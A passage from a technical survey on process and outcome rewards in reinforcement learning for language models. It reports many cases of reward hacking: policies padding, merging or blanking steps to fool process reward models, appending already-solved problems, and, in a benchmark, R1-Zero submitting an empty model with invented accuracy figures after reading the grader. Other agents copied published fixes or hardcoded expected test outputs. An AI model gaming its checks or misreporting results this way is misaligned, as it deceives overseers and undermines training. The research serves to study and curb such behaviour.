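Using the minimum step score delays reward hacking but does not prevent it. In every run with PRM scores alone, the share of right answers eventually dropped sharply while the PRM's scores kept rising. For the main model, this happened at around step 270. The policy had learned to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The PRM processes text from left to right and cannot detect that nothing will follow, so it does not penalize such an opening. Unlike the sum, which had rewarded too many steps, the minimum rewarded too few because each additional step could lower the score. Adding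 the known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented the reward hacking.

Checking final answers against known ones can miss flaws in the rest of the solution. In a run with the PRM rewards doubled, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker marked them correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

Because a single low score determines the minimum, it also gives more weight than the sum to the PRM's mistakes. Suppose a ten-step solution is entirely correct, but the PRM scores nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0.2 because it does not recognize the method. The mistake lowers the sum from 9.0 to 8.3, or about 8%, and the minimum from 0.9 to 0.2, or about 78%.

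### Rewarding the scorer's verdict

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM without human labels or known answers. A language model with 32 billion parameters checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. A smaller model then learned to write such checks. It explains and judges each step, then gives a verdict y on the whole solution, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

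Another version of the PRM, which gives judgements without explanations, scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 66.4 of a PRM whose training data had been checked using the known answers. Rahman and colleagues think that access to the answers led the checker to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right and fault sound ones when it was wrong.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using the PRM that writes explanations, and tried four rewards. In the table, n is the number of steps and k is the number the PRM judged correct.

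| Reward | Formula | How the policy exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | y | Added a different problem that it could solve |
| Verdict and step average | 0.6y + 0.4k/n | Split simple operations into many small steps |
| Selective advantage | Advantage from y, but 0 for steps whose own judgement points the other way | Wrote ever more steps |
| Global step reward | 0.8 × advantage from y + 0.2 × normalized scores of this and later steps | Put the whole solution into one step |

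In the first and most damaging exploit, the policy failed at the given problem and then appended an unrelated one that it had already solved, which the PRM scored instead. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on three of the six test benchmarks fell to nearly zero. Requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it, stopped this.

Averaging over steps leads to padding, as in the four-solution table, because extra correct steps dilute a wrong one. The policy solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but took 39 steps later, breaking simple additions into several parts. Selective advantage is meant to avoid punishing good steps in failed solutions or rewarding bad steps in successful ones. But as solutions grew longer, the PRM found fewer of the mistakes, so selective advantage had little left to select.

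The global step reward led to the opposite behaviour. It divides each step's score by the number of steps, so each step in a solution with ten correct steps earns 0.1, while a solution written as a single step earns 1 at once.

Penalizing extra steps can reduce padding, but a policy can also avoid the penalty by changing how it formats its steps. In *Beyond Token Length* (2025), a policy that lost reward for unnecessary steps first became more concise, then began merging several steps into one paragraph, which the program counted as one step.

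The policy solved an average of 47.4% of the problems across six mathematics benchmarks when it was trained with the verdict as its only reward and the strict format in place, compared with 43.9% when it was trained on known final answers. Some benchmarks have only a few dozen problems, but the advantage held on all six when Rahman and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

The best-known result therefore came from rewarding whole attempts rather than individual steps. The policy received one number per attempt, and GRPO gave every token the same credit, as it does with a final-answer check. Only the overseer's method of arriving at that number was different. In a comparison on three of the benchmarks, the policy averaged 33.5% when the overseer gave only a verdict, 34.0% when it judged each step without explaining, and 41.1% when it also wrote explanations. Most of the gain came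 from the explanations, probably because they made the verdict more accurate.

Step judgements still helped when selective advantage used them only to decide which steps share in the credit for the verdict, and never added them up. On the same three benchmarks, this method reached 44.0%, about three points more than the verdict alone.

The result does not show that a PRM is a better source of reward than a check against the correct answer. The policy had 7 billion parameters, while the PRM had 14 billion and had learned from a model with 32 billion, so the PRM's verdicts may have passed some of the larger models' knowledge to the policy. A check of the final answer provides no such knowledge. It also rewards correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, which the ProcessBench figures suggest are common on hard problems.

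### Unfamiliar methods and self-correction

A PRM that marks down sound steps because they look unusual will keep the policy to methods the overseer already knows. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the PRM approves unsound steps because they look normal, the policy may learn to sound right while becoming less reliable.

Most of the published evidence is about reward models approving unsound steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that several kinds of PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. It attributes this partly to the training data, in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones even in failed solutions. About 73% of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct.

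How often process reward models (PRMs) reject valid but unfamiliar methods is much less well measured. ProcessBench counts how often a PRM flags an error in a correct solution, but it groups problems by source and difficulty and doesn't classify solutions by how unusual their method is. A low score on its hardest problems could therefore come from unfamiliar methods or from harder steps.

Some evidence suggests that PRMs can recognize rare solutions. Lightman and colleagues show a trigonometry problem that GPT-4 solved in only 0.1% of its attempts, because the solution needs several identities in an order that is hard to guess. At that rate, only about two of the 1,860 attempts would have been right, and the PRM picked one of them. But they chose this example for display, so it does not show how often a PRM picks out such rare solutions. Each step also used a standard identity, which is easier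 to check than a new kind of argument.

Other ways of scoring steps more openly assume a particular route to the solution. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many process rewards, including one that compared intermediate values with expected ones. Such a reward can fail to credit a correct solution that never calculates those values. None of the designs worked, and those that seemed plausible for linear algebra differed greatly from those for logical inference.

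The failure to reward self-correction is a clearer problem, because it follows from how the labels and rewards work. Suppose a policy makes a mistake at step 2, corrects it at step 3 and reaches the right answer. If the PRM scores the mistake at 0.1 and the other steps at 0.9, the minimum is 0.1, the same as if the policy had never corrected the mistake. In PURE, the steps after the lowest-scoring one have a return of 0, so the PRM does not encourage the policy to repair the mistake. A PRM trained on labels like those of Uesato and colleagues may do worse, since every step after a major mistake was labelled incorrect, including the repair.

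Some checkers reject signs of doubt outright. One checking prompt in *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* requires solutions to be free of doubt or speculation, and lists "let us assume" among the phrases to avoid. Training a policy with such a checker would discourage it from questioning its own work.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) divides a model's reasoning into separate thoughts. When the final answer is wrong, it penalizes only the thoughts that led to that answer, to avoid discouraging promising ideas the model had not finished exploring. When the answer is right, it rewards correct thoughts and penalizes incorrect ones. These rewards and penalties are stronger the more reliably the model already solves the problem. If every attempt fails, there are no correct solutions to reward, and the method falls back on ordinary GRPO with outcome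 rewards.

Adding an outcome reward also makes repairs worthwhile and protects unfamiliar methods to some extent. Suppose the PRM's minimum score is 0.9 for a familiar method and 0.2 for an unfamiliar one, and a right answer adds 1. If the familiar method works half the time and the unfamiliar one 90% of the time, the familiar method scores 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 on average and the unfamiliar one 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, so training favours the worse method. The unfamiliar method would score higher only if it succeeded more than 70 percentage points more often, or if the designer gave the outcome more weight. With a weight of 2, it averages 2.0 against 1.9.

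## Step scores computed from outcomes

A program can compute step scores without human judgement by having a policy finish the task from each step and checking the final results. The scores depend heavily on which policy finishes the task.

### Labels from rollouts

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined a good step in a mathematical solution as one from which a language model can still reach the right answer. To score a step, the model writes several rollouts from that point, and a program compares their final answers with the known one. The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any succeeds and 0 otherwise.

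Suppose 6 of 8 rollouts succeed when they start just before a step, and 2 of 8 succeed when they start just after it. The success rate falls from 0.75 to 0.25, a change of −0.5, so the step seems harmful. The hard label doesn't show this, because two successes are enough to make it 1. With eight rollouts on each side, the change has a standard error of about 0.22, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to −0.9.

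Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step and trained a PRM on the hard labels. They then used PPO to train Mistral-7B, an open language model:

| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before PPO) | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| ORM, once per solution | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PRM, at every step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Both reward models learned from automatic checks of final answers, so the extra two points probably came from easier credit assignment. But the PRM's labels took far more computing to produce. A 16-step solution needs 128 rollouts at eight per step.

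One way to save rollouts is to look only for the first wrong step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM does this with a binary search. The search tests the middle of the solution, then the middle of whichever half must contain the first mistake, and so on. For 16 steps, that takes about four tests, or 32 rollouts. The search works only if rollouts keep failing after the first mistake, which isn't true when the model can recover from it.

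### What the rollout policy can finish

The success rate of rollouts after a step estimates Q(s, a) under μ, the policy that generates them. It therefore measures how likely μ is to succeed from there, not whether the step itself is right.

Suppose a problem has two valid solutions, a long one by cases and a short one by symmetry. The policy μ succeeds 60% of the time when it uses cases but only 10% of the time when it uses symmetry. If it starts with cases in 80% of its attempts and symmetry in the rest, its success rate before the first step is 0.5. The first step towards the symmetry argument then lowers that rate by 0.4, even if another policy could finish the argument 95% of the time. A wrong step from which μ recovers 55% of the time raises the rate by 0.05. Scoring steps by the change in μ's own success rate therefore favours methods that μ can already carry out.

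Hard labels have the same problem. If μ succeeds in 10% of rollouts from a correct step, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time, and the correct step gets a 0. If μ recovers from a wrong step in 20% of rollouts, at least one of the eight succeeds 83% of the time, and the wrong step gets a 1. With more rollouts, more of the correct steps get a 1, but so do more of the wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. The hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time when a model with 70 billion parameters wrote four rollouts per step. Agreement fell with more rollouts, which they attributed to wrong steps being labelled correct. Larger models gave better labels, as did models that had already seen the problems in training.

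The labels are much less reliable on harder problems. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Alibaba's Qwen team trained similar PRMs on labels from three sources and tested them on ProcessBench. The last two columns cover only ProcessBench's hardest problems, which come from Omni-MATH.

| Source of the labels | Labelled solutions | Average F1 | First mistake found | Sound solutions passed |
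|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

The PRM trained on rollouts wrongly flagged a mistake in nearly half of the correct solutions to the hardest problems. One would expect this if many correct steps had been labeled 0 because μ could not reach the right answer from them. On the easy GSM8K problems, where μ rarely fails, rollout labels gave the best result of the three.

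However, a PRM that the Qwen team trained on the Math-Shepherd labels was too lenient. It accepted 95% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but found the first mistake in only 4% of the flawed ones. Rollout labels can therefore make a PRM too strict or too lenient, depending on the problems and on μ.

The Qwen team got better results by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and a judging model agreed on where the first mistake was. A PRM trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, did about as well as one trained on all of it with the judging model's labels. Training on more data filtered the same way produced a 7-billion-parameter PRM that scored 73.5, but o1-mini, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9 when asked to check the steps.

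Researchers disagree about whether to use soft or hard labels. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains a PRM on the success rate itself, so that uncertain cases near 0.5 have less influence. The Qwen team found little difference between the two before filtering, but hard labels did clearly better afterwards. They argue that a step is either correct or not, and that a soft label of 0.3 makes a correct step on a hard problem look like a mistake. This seems right for finding mistakes, but a designer who wants to know how much a step helped needs the success rate, which a hard label discards.

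### Success rates and changes in them

A designer can turn success rates into step rewards by rewarding either the success rate after each step, which is Q under μ, or the change in that rate that the step makes, which is the advantage under μ. Only the change is safe to use when training adds up the rewards over the whole attempt.

Suppose the success rate starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.75, then 0.25, and finally 1 when the attempt ends in the right answer. The changes are +0.25, −0.5 and +0.75, which add up to 0.5. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final result minus the starting success rate.

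Jia and colleagues prove the general version, which also holds when the task involves chance and when rewards arrive along the way. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, and J_A(π) its expected total when the step rewards are advantages under μ. Then

J_A(π) = J(π) − J(μ)

Since J(μ) does not depend on π, both totals rank all policies in the same order. This holds for any μ, however weak. In the example with two solutions, a successful attempt by symmetry gets −0.4 for its first step, then +0.9 over the rest as the success rate rises from 0.1 to 1. A successful attempt by cases gets +0.1 and then +0.4. Both total 0.5, so a policy that can finish the symmetry argument more often than the argument by cases will learn to use symmetry.

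The theorem also allows for errors in estimating the advantages. If the root-mean-square error is ε, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

2H√C · ε + ε_alg

where H is the number of steps and C measures how well the data cover the situations that any policy might reach. The last term, ε_alg, is the shortfall from imperfect training on the estimated rewards.

Rewarding the success rate itself has no such guarantee. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, an agent first moves to place B or place C, with no reward for the move. At B it can then take a reward of 1 or 0, and at C a reward of 2/3 or 1/2. The policy μ goes to B and always takes the smaller reward, wherever it is. Q for moving to B is therefore 0, and Q for moving to C is 1/2. If the agent takes the larger reward after either move, the totals are:

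| Route | True rewards | Q under μ as the reward | Advantage under μ as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

With Q as the reward, the agent learns to go to C and loses 1/3, because Q counts the same reward twice. When the agent moves to C, it gets credit for the 1/2 that μ would collect there, and it then receives the full 2/3 as well. The advantage at C adds only 1/6, the amount by which the agent beats μ.

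The guarantee for advantages needs a full optimization horizon. With a one-step horizon, the agent compares 0 for moving to B with 1/2 for moving to C, and goes to C. It still does better than μ, which ends up with 0. In general, such an agent never does worse than μ, because the best action in each state never has a negative advantage, so by the equation above the total cannot fall below J(μ). But it may do much worse than the best policy, because μ acts poorly at B and the value of moving there therefore doesn't reflect the reward of 1.

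Neither reward corrects a flawed check of the results. If a rollout can pass the tests in the repair job by storing the expected answers, a step that prepares for this scores well, even with a one-step horizon. Approval based on outcomes therefore makes multi-step reward hacking possible again.

### Rollouts from the policy in training

The simplest choice for μ is the policy being trained. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses rollouts from this policy to replace the value network in PPO. For each step of each training attempt, it samples nine rollouts from the current policy and uses the change in success rate across the step as the advantage of every token in that step. It uses the rollouts only for scoring, not as training examples.

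This works easily with text because a model can resume from any point, given the preceding text. μ also improves along with the policy. Once the policy becomes better at finishing the symmetry argument, the next batch of rollouts gives the argument's first step a higher score. No trained model supplies the scores, so there is no fixed PRM whose mistakes the policy can learn to exploit.

To test the usual value network, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared its estimates with accurate success rates computed from 256 rollouts per step. For most of the training, the network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps from the same point. Its estimates also got worse towards the end of a solution, perhaps because later steps look less like anything in its training data. Most steps hardly changed the chance of success, which helps explain why methods like GRPO can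 give every token the same credit and still work.

Better credit assignment made up for the time spent on the extra rollouts. With the new method, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on MATH problems matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth as many updates and a third of the time, although each update took up to five times as long. A 7-billion-parameter model needed about a third as many updates and two-thirds of the time to match PPO's best. The new method also reached higher final accuracy than PPO and GRPO. All methods trained on the same number of attempts, not counting the extra rollouts.

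### Rollouts from a different policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that the learning policy, π, is a poor choice for μ. On average, π's own advantages push training in the same direction as the outcome reward already does. They can reduce noise, as in VinePPO, but add no new information. If π almost always fails, its success rate is close to 0 before and after every step, so its advantages are close to 0 too.

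A very strong μ is no better, because it can solve the problem after almost any step. Its success rate stays near 1 whether the step was useful, pointless or wrong. Setlur and colleagues therefore look for a policy of intermediate strength, which they call a prover.

One way to make a prover is to let π try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If π succeeds with probability Q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. Suppose π succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% of the time after another:

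| Attempts (K) | After the weaker step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The difference doubles with four attempts but almost disappears with 32. In tests with Google's smallest Gemma 2 model, four attempts also gave better results than two or 32.

The prover must also broadly agree with π about which steps are good. For a small update, Setlur and colleagues prove that the guaranteed improvement grows with

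Var[A_μ(s, a)] + E[A_μ(s, a) · A_π(s, a)]

where the variance and the average are over the actions that π would take. The first term is large if the prover's advantages clearly separate these actions. The second is negative if the prover tends to favour actions that are bad for π. Nothing in the formula requires the prover to be the better problem solver. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for training a 9-billion-parameter policy.

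Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict the prover's advantages, which avoids running new rollouts for every attempt. When these models guided a search that built solutions step by step and kept the most promising ones, accuracy was more than 8% higher than when an ORM chose among complete solutions, and the search needed 1.5 to 5 times less compute for the same result. In reinforcement learning, adding the step scores to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 6% over the ORM alone and made learning 5 to 6 times as sample-efficient. Earlier gains from automatically labelled PRMs had been only 1 to 2%.

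They also tried adding the prover's success rate instead of the change in it. In several training runs, the policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and then rush through the rest in one long step. Asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, it answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. The rephrasing step earned a high score because a capable prover could still solve the problem after it. Scoring the change in success rate would have given that step about 0.

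This failure has a different cause from the one in Jia and colleagues' counterexample. Setlur and colleagues use the prover's score only for the current step, so nothing is counted twice. Within a state, Q and the advantage differ by the same amount for every action, so with perfect information the choice between them would not matter. But training uses only the few actions that the policy samples. If all of them get a positive reward, the one the policy samples most often becomes even more likely.

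Counting the prover's score for only one step has another consequence, which is that the guarantee of Jia and colleagues no longer applies. The reward for a step is in effect

Q_π(s, a) + α · A_μ(s, a)

where α sets the weight of the prover's opinion. Return to the problem with two solutions, and suppose π has learned to finish by symmetry 95% of the time and by cases 60% of the time, while the prover is still at 10% and 60%. With α = 1, the first step by symmetry scores 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55 and the first step by cases 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so training favours the worse method. With α = 0.5, the scores are 0.75 and 0.65, and the better method wins. A prover with too much weight can therefore hold back a policy that has overtaken it.

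This did not noticeably happen in the experiments, although π overtook its fixed prover within a few updates. Combined with the search, the trained policies solved many problems in 16 or 32 attempts that the original model had failed to solve in 256. Setlur and colleagues expect updating the prover during training to help further but did not test it.

### Scores from a model trained only on results

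Some methods get step scores without any rollouts from intermediate steps. As *SCAN* (2025) notes, a language model trained on judgements of whole answers can also serve as a reward model. The score of a solution y is the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write it than a reference model:

r(y) = β · log [ P_trained(y) / P_reference(y) ]

where β is a scaling factor. A language model writes one token at a time, so the logarithm for the whole solution is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. Each token, and so each step, gets its own share of the score for free. PRIME, a training method from 2025, uses such shares as step rewards.

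But the training labels apply only to the total, so a model can get the totals right and still credit the wrong steps. The Qwen team tested two PRMs of this type, called EurusPRM, and they averaged only about 31 on ProcessBench. When they scored complete solutions, the lowest score fell on the last step more than 40% of the time. That step usually contains the answer, so the models were still largely scoring results. However, ProcessBench measured how well the models find mistakes, not how well a policy learns from their scores.

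### Current practice

None of these methods had become standard by 2026, when most training still assigned credit using the return of whole attempts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* treats the alternatives as underexplored rather than failed, and notes that some researchers expect value networks to help with long tasks.

The evidence for the alternatives is also getting old. VinePPO and the provers did well in 2024, but the reinforcement learning used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the problems came from GSM8K and MATH, which strong models now solve easily. For finding mistakes, combining rollouts with a model's judgement worked better than rollouts alone in the Qwen results. For training a policy, rewarding the change in the success rate has better theory and results behind it, but whether it is worth the compute depends on the length of the task.

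In the software-repair set-up described earlier, an attempt averages 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Running nine rollouts from every turn would mean 576 rollouts, each about half as long as a full attempt on average. Scoring one attempt would take about 38 million tokens, enough for 288 additional full attempts. The program would also have to restore the files and running software to their state at each turn, which is harder than resuming a text.

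## Outcome rewards in reasoning models and long agent tasks

Most developers of reasoning models settled on outcome rewards in 2025. A program can check a final answer with little compute, the check is harder to exploit than a trained reward model, and the best base models already solved enough hard problems to learn from results alone. Developers now train coding agents the same way on tasks that take dozens of turns, where credit assignment is harder and the final check is easier to exploit.

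### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a base model with 671 billion parameters and trained it with GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic problems, without first teaching it to imitate worked solutions. Each attempt received the sum of two rewards:

- accuracy: whether the final answer matches the known one, or whether the program passes a set of tests
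- format: whether the reasoning stands between the required tags

Neither reward depends on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternatives, although it received no reward specifically for these behaviors. A PRM trained to mark every step after a mistake as wrong might have discouraged it from correcting its mistakes.

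The starting accuracy of 15.6% matters because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question, and if a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, about 93% of groups that size contain at least one right answer. This fits the theory of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, in which learning from outcomes is practical only if the base model already has a reasonable chance of success. DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. But a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics reached 22.3% with this method, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version, so size was probably not the only obstacle.

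R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so for R1, DeepSeek added some training on readable examples and a reward for the share of words in the right language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME.

DeepSeek still used trained reward models for tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 training steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

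### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a single step.
2. It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and people cannot label steps on the scale required.
3. The policy inevitably learns to exploit the PRM, and retraining the PRM takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

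DeepSeek found process reward models (PRMs) useful for choosing among finished solutions and for guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It adds that its failure with PRMs does not prove that they cannot work.

Only DeepSeek's first two reasons are specific to step rewards. The third, reward hacking, applies to trained scorers in general, and DeepSeek also avoided trained outcome reward models for reasoning tasks because of it. This objection would not apply to a step score that a policy could not exploit.

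### Judging whole proofs

Checking the final answer doesn't work for proofs, because the reasoning itself is what must be judged. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a verifier, a language model that reads a finished proof, lists its problems and gives the whole proof one score. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed proof.

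Shao and colleagues trained the verifier to match scores from mathematical experts. At first its reward depended only on the score, so it could earn full reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while inventing the problems it listed. They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems existed and justified the score. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate.

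The policy that writes proofs also has to assess its own work. If the format is right, its reward is

R = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-score) · (quality of the self-assessment)

where the accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the policy's score for its proof and the verifier's. If the quality of the self-assessment is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
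|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a failure earns more than claiming success, but a correct proof earns far more than either.

Experts confirmed that the trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computing because the search started with 64 proofs per problem, ran 64 checks on each, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

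This is still an outcome reward, because each proof receives one score at the end. Rahman and colleagues got their best-known result in a similar way, by having a model examine the steps and then give a verdict on the whole solution. The verifier checks whether each step follows without comparing the proof to a reference solution, so the policy is free to choose its own steps.

But the verifier is a trained model and can make mistakes, particularly once the policy writes proofs that are harder to check. Shao and colleagues kept retraining it on new proofs. To label each proof, they ran several independent checks and used meta-verification to confirm any problems the checks found. In the last two rounds, this process replaced all human labels.

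Formal proof checkers avoid the problem of a fallible judge. In a language such as Lean, a proof is code, and the checker accepts it only if every inference follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. It therefore accepts a strange but valid argument as readily as a familiar one, but it does not check whether a valid step is useful. A policy rewarded for every valid step could accumulate reward by proving trivial lemmas, so the reward should depend on proving the theorem. Even then, if someone translates the theorem into Lean incorrectly, the policy can earn full reward by proving the wrong statement.

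### Tests as rewards for coding agents

Software tasks usually use tests to check the outcome. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes how the team turns real GitHub repairs into training tasks. A program separates each repair into the fix and the tests that came with it, and keeps the task only if the tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code. The agent receives the faulty code and a description of the problem, and its reward depends on whether the tests pass.

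This procedure shows that the tests can distinguish one correct repair from the original fault, but not that they match the description. In some tasks, the tests checked something unrelated, or required a spelling mistake from the original repair. Some descriptions referred to private conversations that the agent could not read. In such cases, the tests can reject a correct repair or accept an incorrect one.

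The Qwen team built an agent that inspects each task and filters out the bad ones. Poor descriptions or tests were much more common among tasks that a model never solved. A designer who assumes that unsolved tasks are merely difficult may use much of the training budget on tasks with unreliable rewards. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two of three repair benchmarks and gave similar results on the third.

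Tests cover only part of what people want from software. For web pages, the Qwen team uses a model that clicks through the finished page in a browser and scores its appearance and behaviour. For long projects, another agent checks the code against the specification, and the team uses its scores to select training data. These judges cover more of the goal than tests do, but they rely more on open-ended judgement. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays reliable as the policy improves, so developers have to keep improving the checks too.

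### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An outcome reward reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including its mistakes. Suppose a competition problem asks for the smallest value of a symmetric expression. A model can assume that the minimum occurs when all the variables are equal and compute the value there, without proving that it is the smallest. This assumption is false in general but holds for many competition problems. When it holds, the model gets the same reward as it would for a full argument, and the shortcut is easier to learn.

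Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that outcome rewards lose information, because a check of the final answer gives the same score to a valid derivation and to a guess with an invented justification. They argue that this encourages models to guess from misleading patterns and make up the reasoning.

Outcome rewards discourage reasoning that often gives wrong answers. If a careful method succeeds 80% of the time and a shortcut 50% of the time, the careful method earns more reward and becomes more common. But if the shortcut also succeeds 80% of the time on the training problems, the reward doesn't favor the careful method, even if the shortcut does much worse on other problems. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept flawed proofs as correct.

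### Exploiting the final check

Coding agents have more ways to cheat because they can act on their surroundings. They can look for the original fix online, change the tests or write code that handles only the cases they can see. *The Verification Horizon* reports that agents retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3% of training attempts, even after the Qwen team had removed later changes from the code's history and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Some of the difference may come from easier tasks, but outcome rewards reinforce any shortcut that raises the pass rate.

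The team then combined its task filter with monitoring of all the agent's actions. Across three repair benchmarks, the rate of hacked solutions fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Monitoring is a form of process supervision, but it is easier for the overseer than approving each step. An overseer can recognize that copying the published repair is forbidden without knowing the best way to find the fault.

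Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested whether 13 models would cheat when an honest solution was available. The tasks were ordinary multi-step technical work, such as cleaning data, searching logs or speeding up a program. A grader outside the agent's workspace checked the result, and a separate program searched the record of the agent's actions for exploits.

In one task, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. This is multi-step reward hacking, since reading the script helps only once the agent uses what it found.

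The main comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly from supervised examples, while R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was between 12% and 16% in each of the four groups of tasks. V3's reported rate was below 1% in each group, but with the stated number of trials, even a single exploit would give a higher rate than those reported, so the overall comparison deserves more weight.

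Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding new ways to cheat:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The comparison between V3 and R1-Zero does not isolate the effect of outcome rewards. R1-Zero lacks the training that teaches other models to behave as helpful assistants, so some of the difference may come from that. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all their training after pretraining. The low rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that reinforcement learning need not lead to frequent cheating when developers combine it with other training. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

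When Thaman restricted access to files and made the checks stricter, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed.

Tests also become less informative as programs grow. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked features one at a time, while a hidden set checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the results, while a hidden test does both. The specification states that people will use the features together.

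The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the hidden pass rate from the visible one and compared this gap with the number of lines in a reference solution. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines. Size explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21), since some small programs have complicated interactions and some large ones divide easily into separate parts.

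One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary failure. An agent can build each feature without cheating and still fail to make them work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation. For a designer who uses the visible tests as a reward, the problem is the same either way, because a program that fails in real use gets full marks.

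### What changes over many turns

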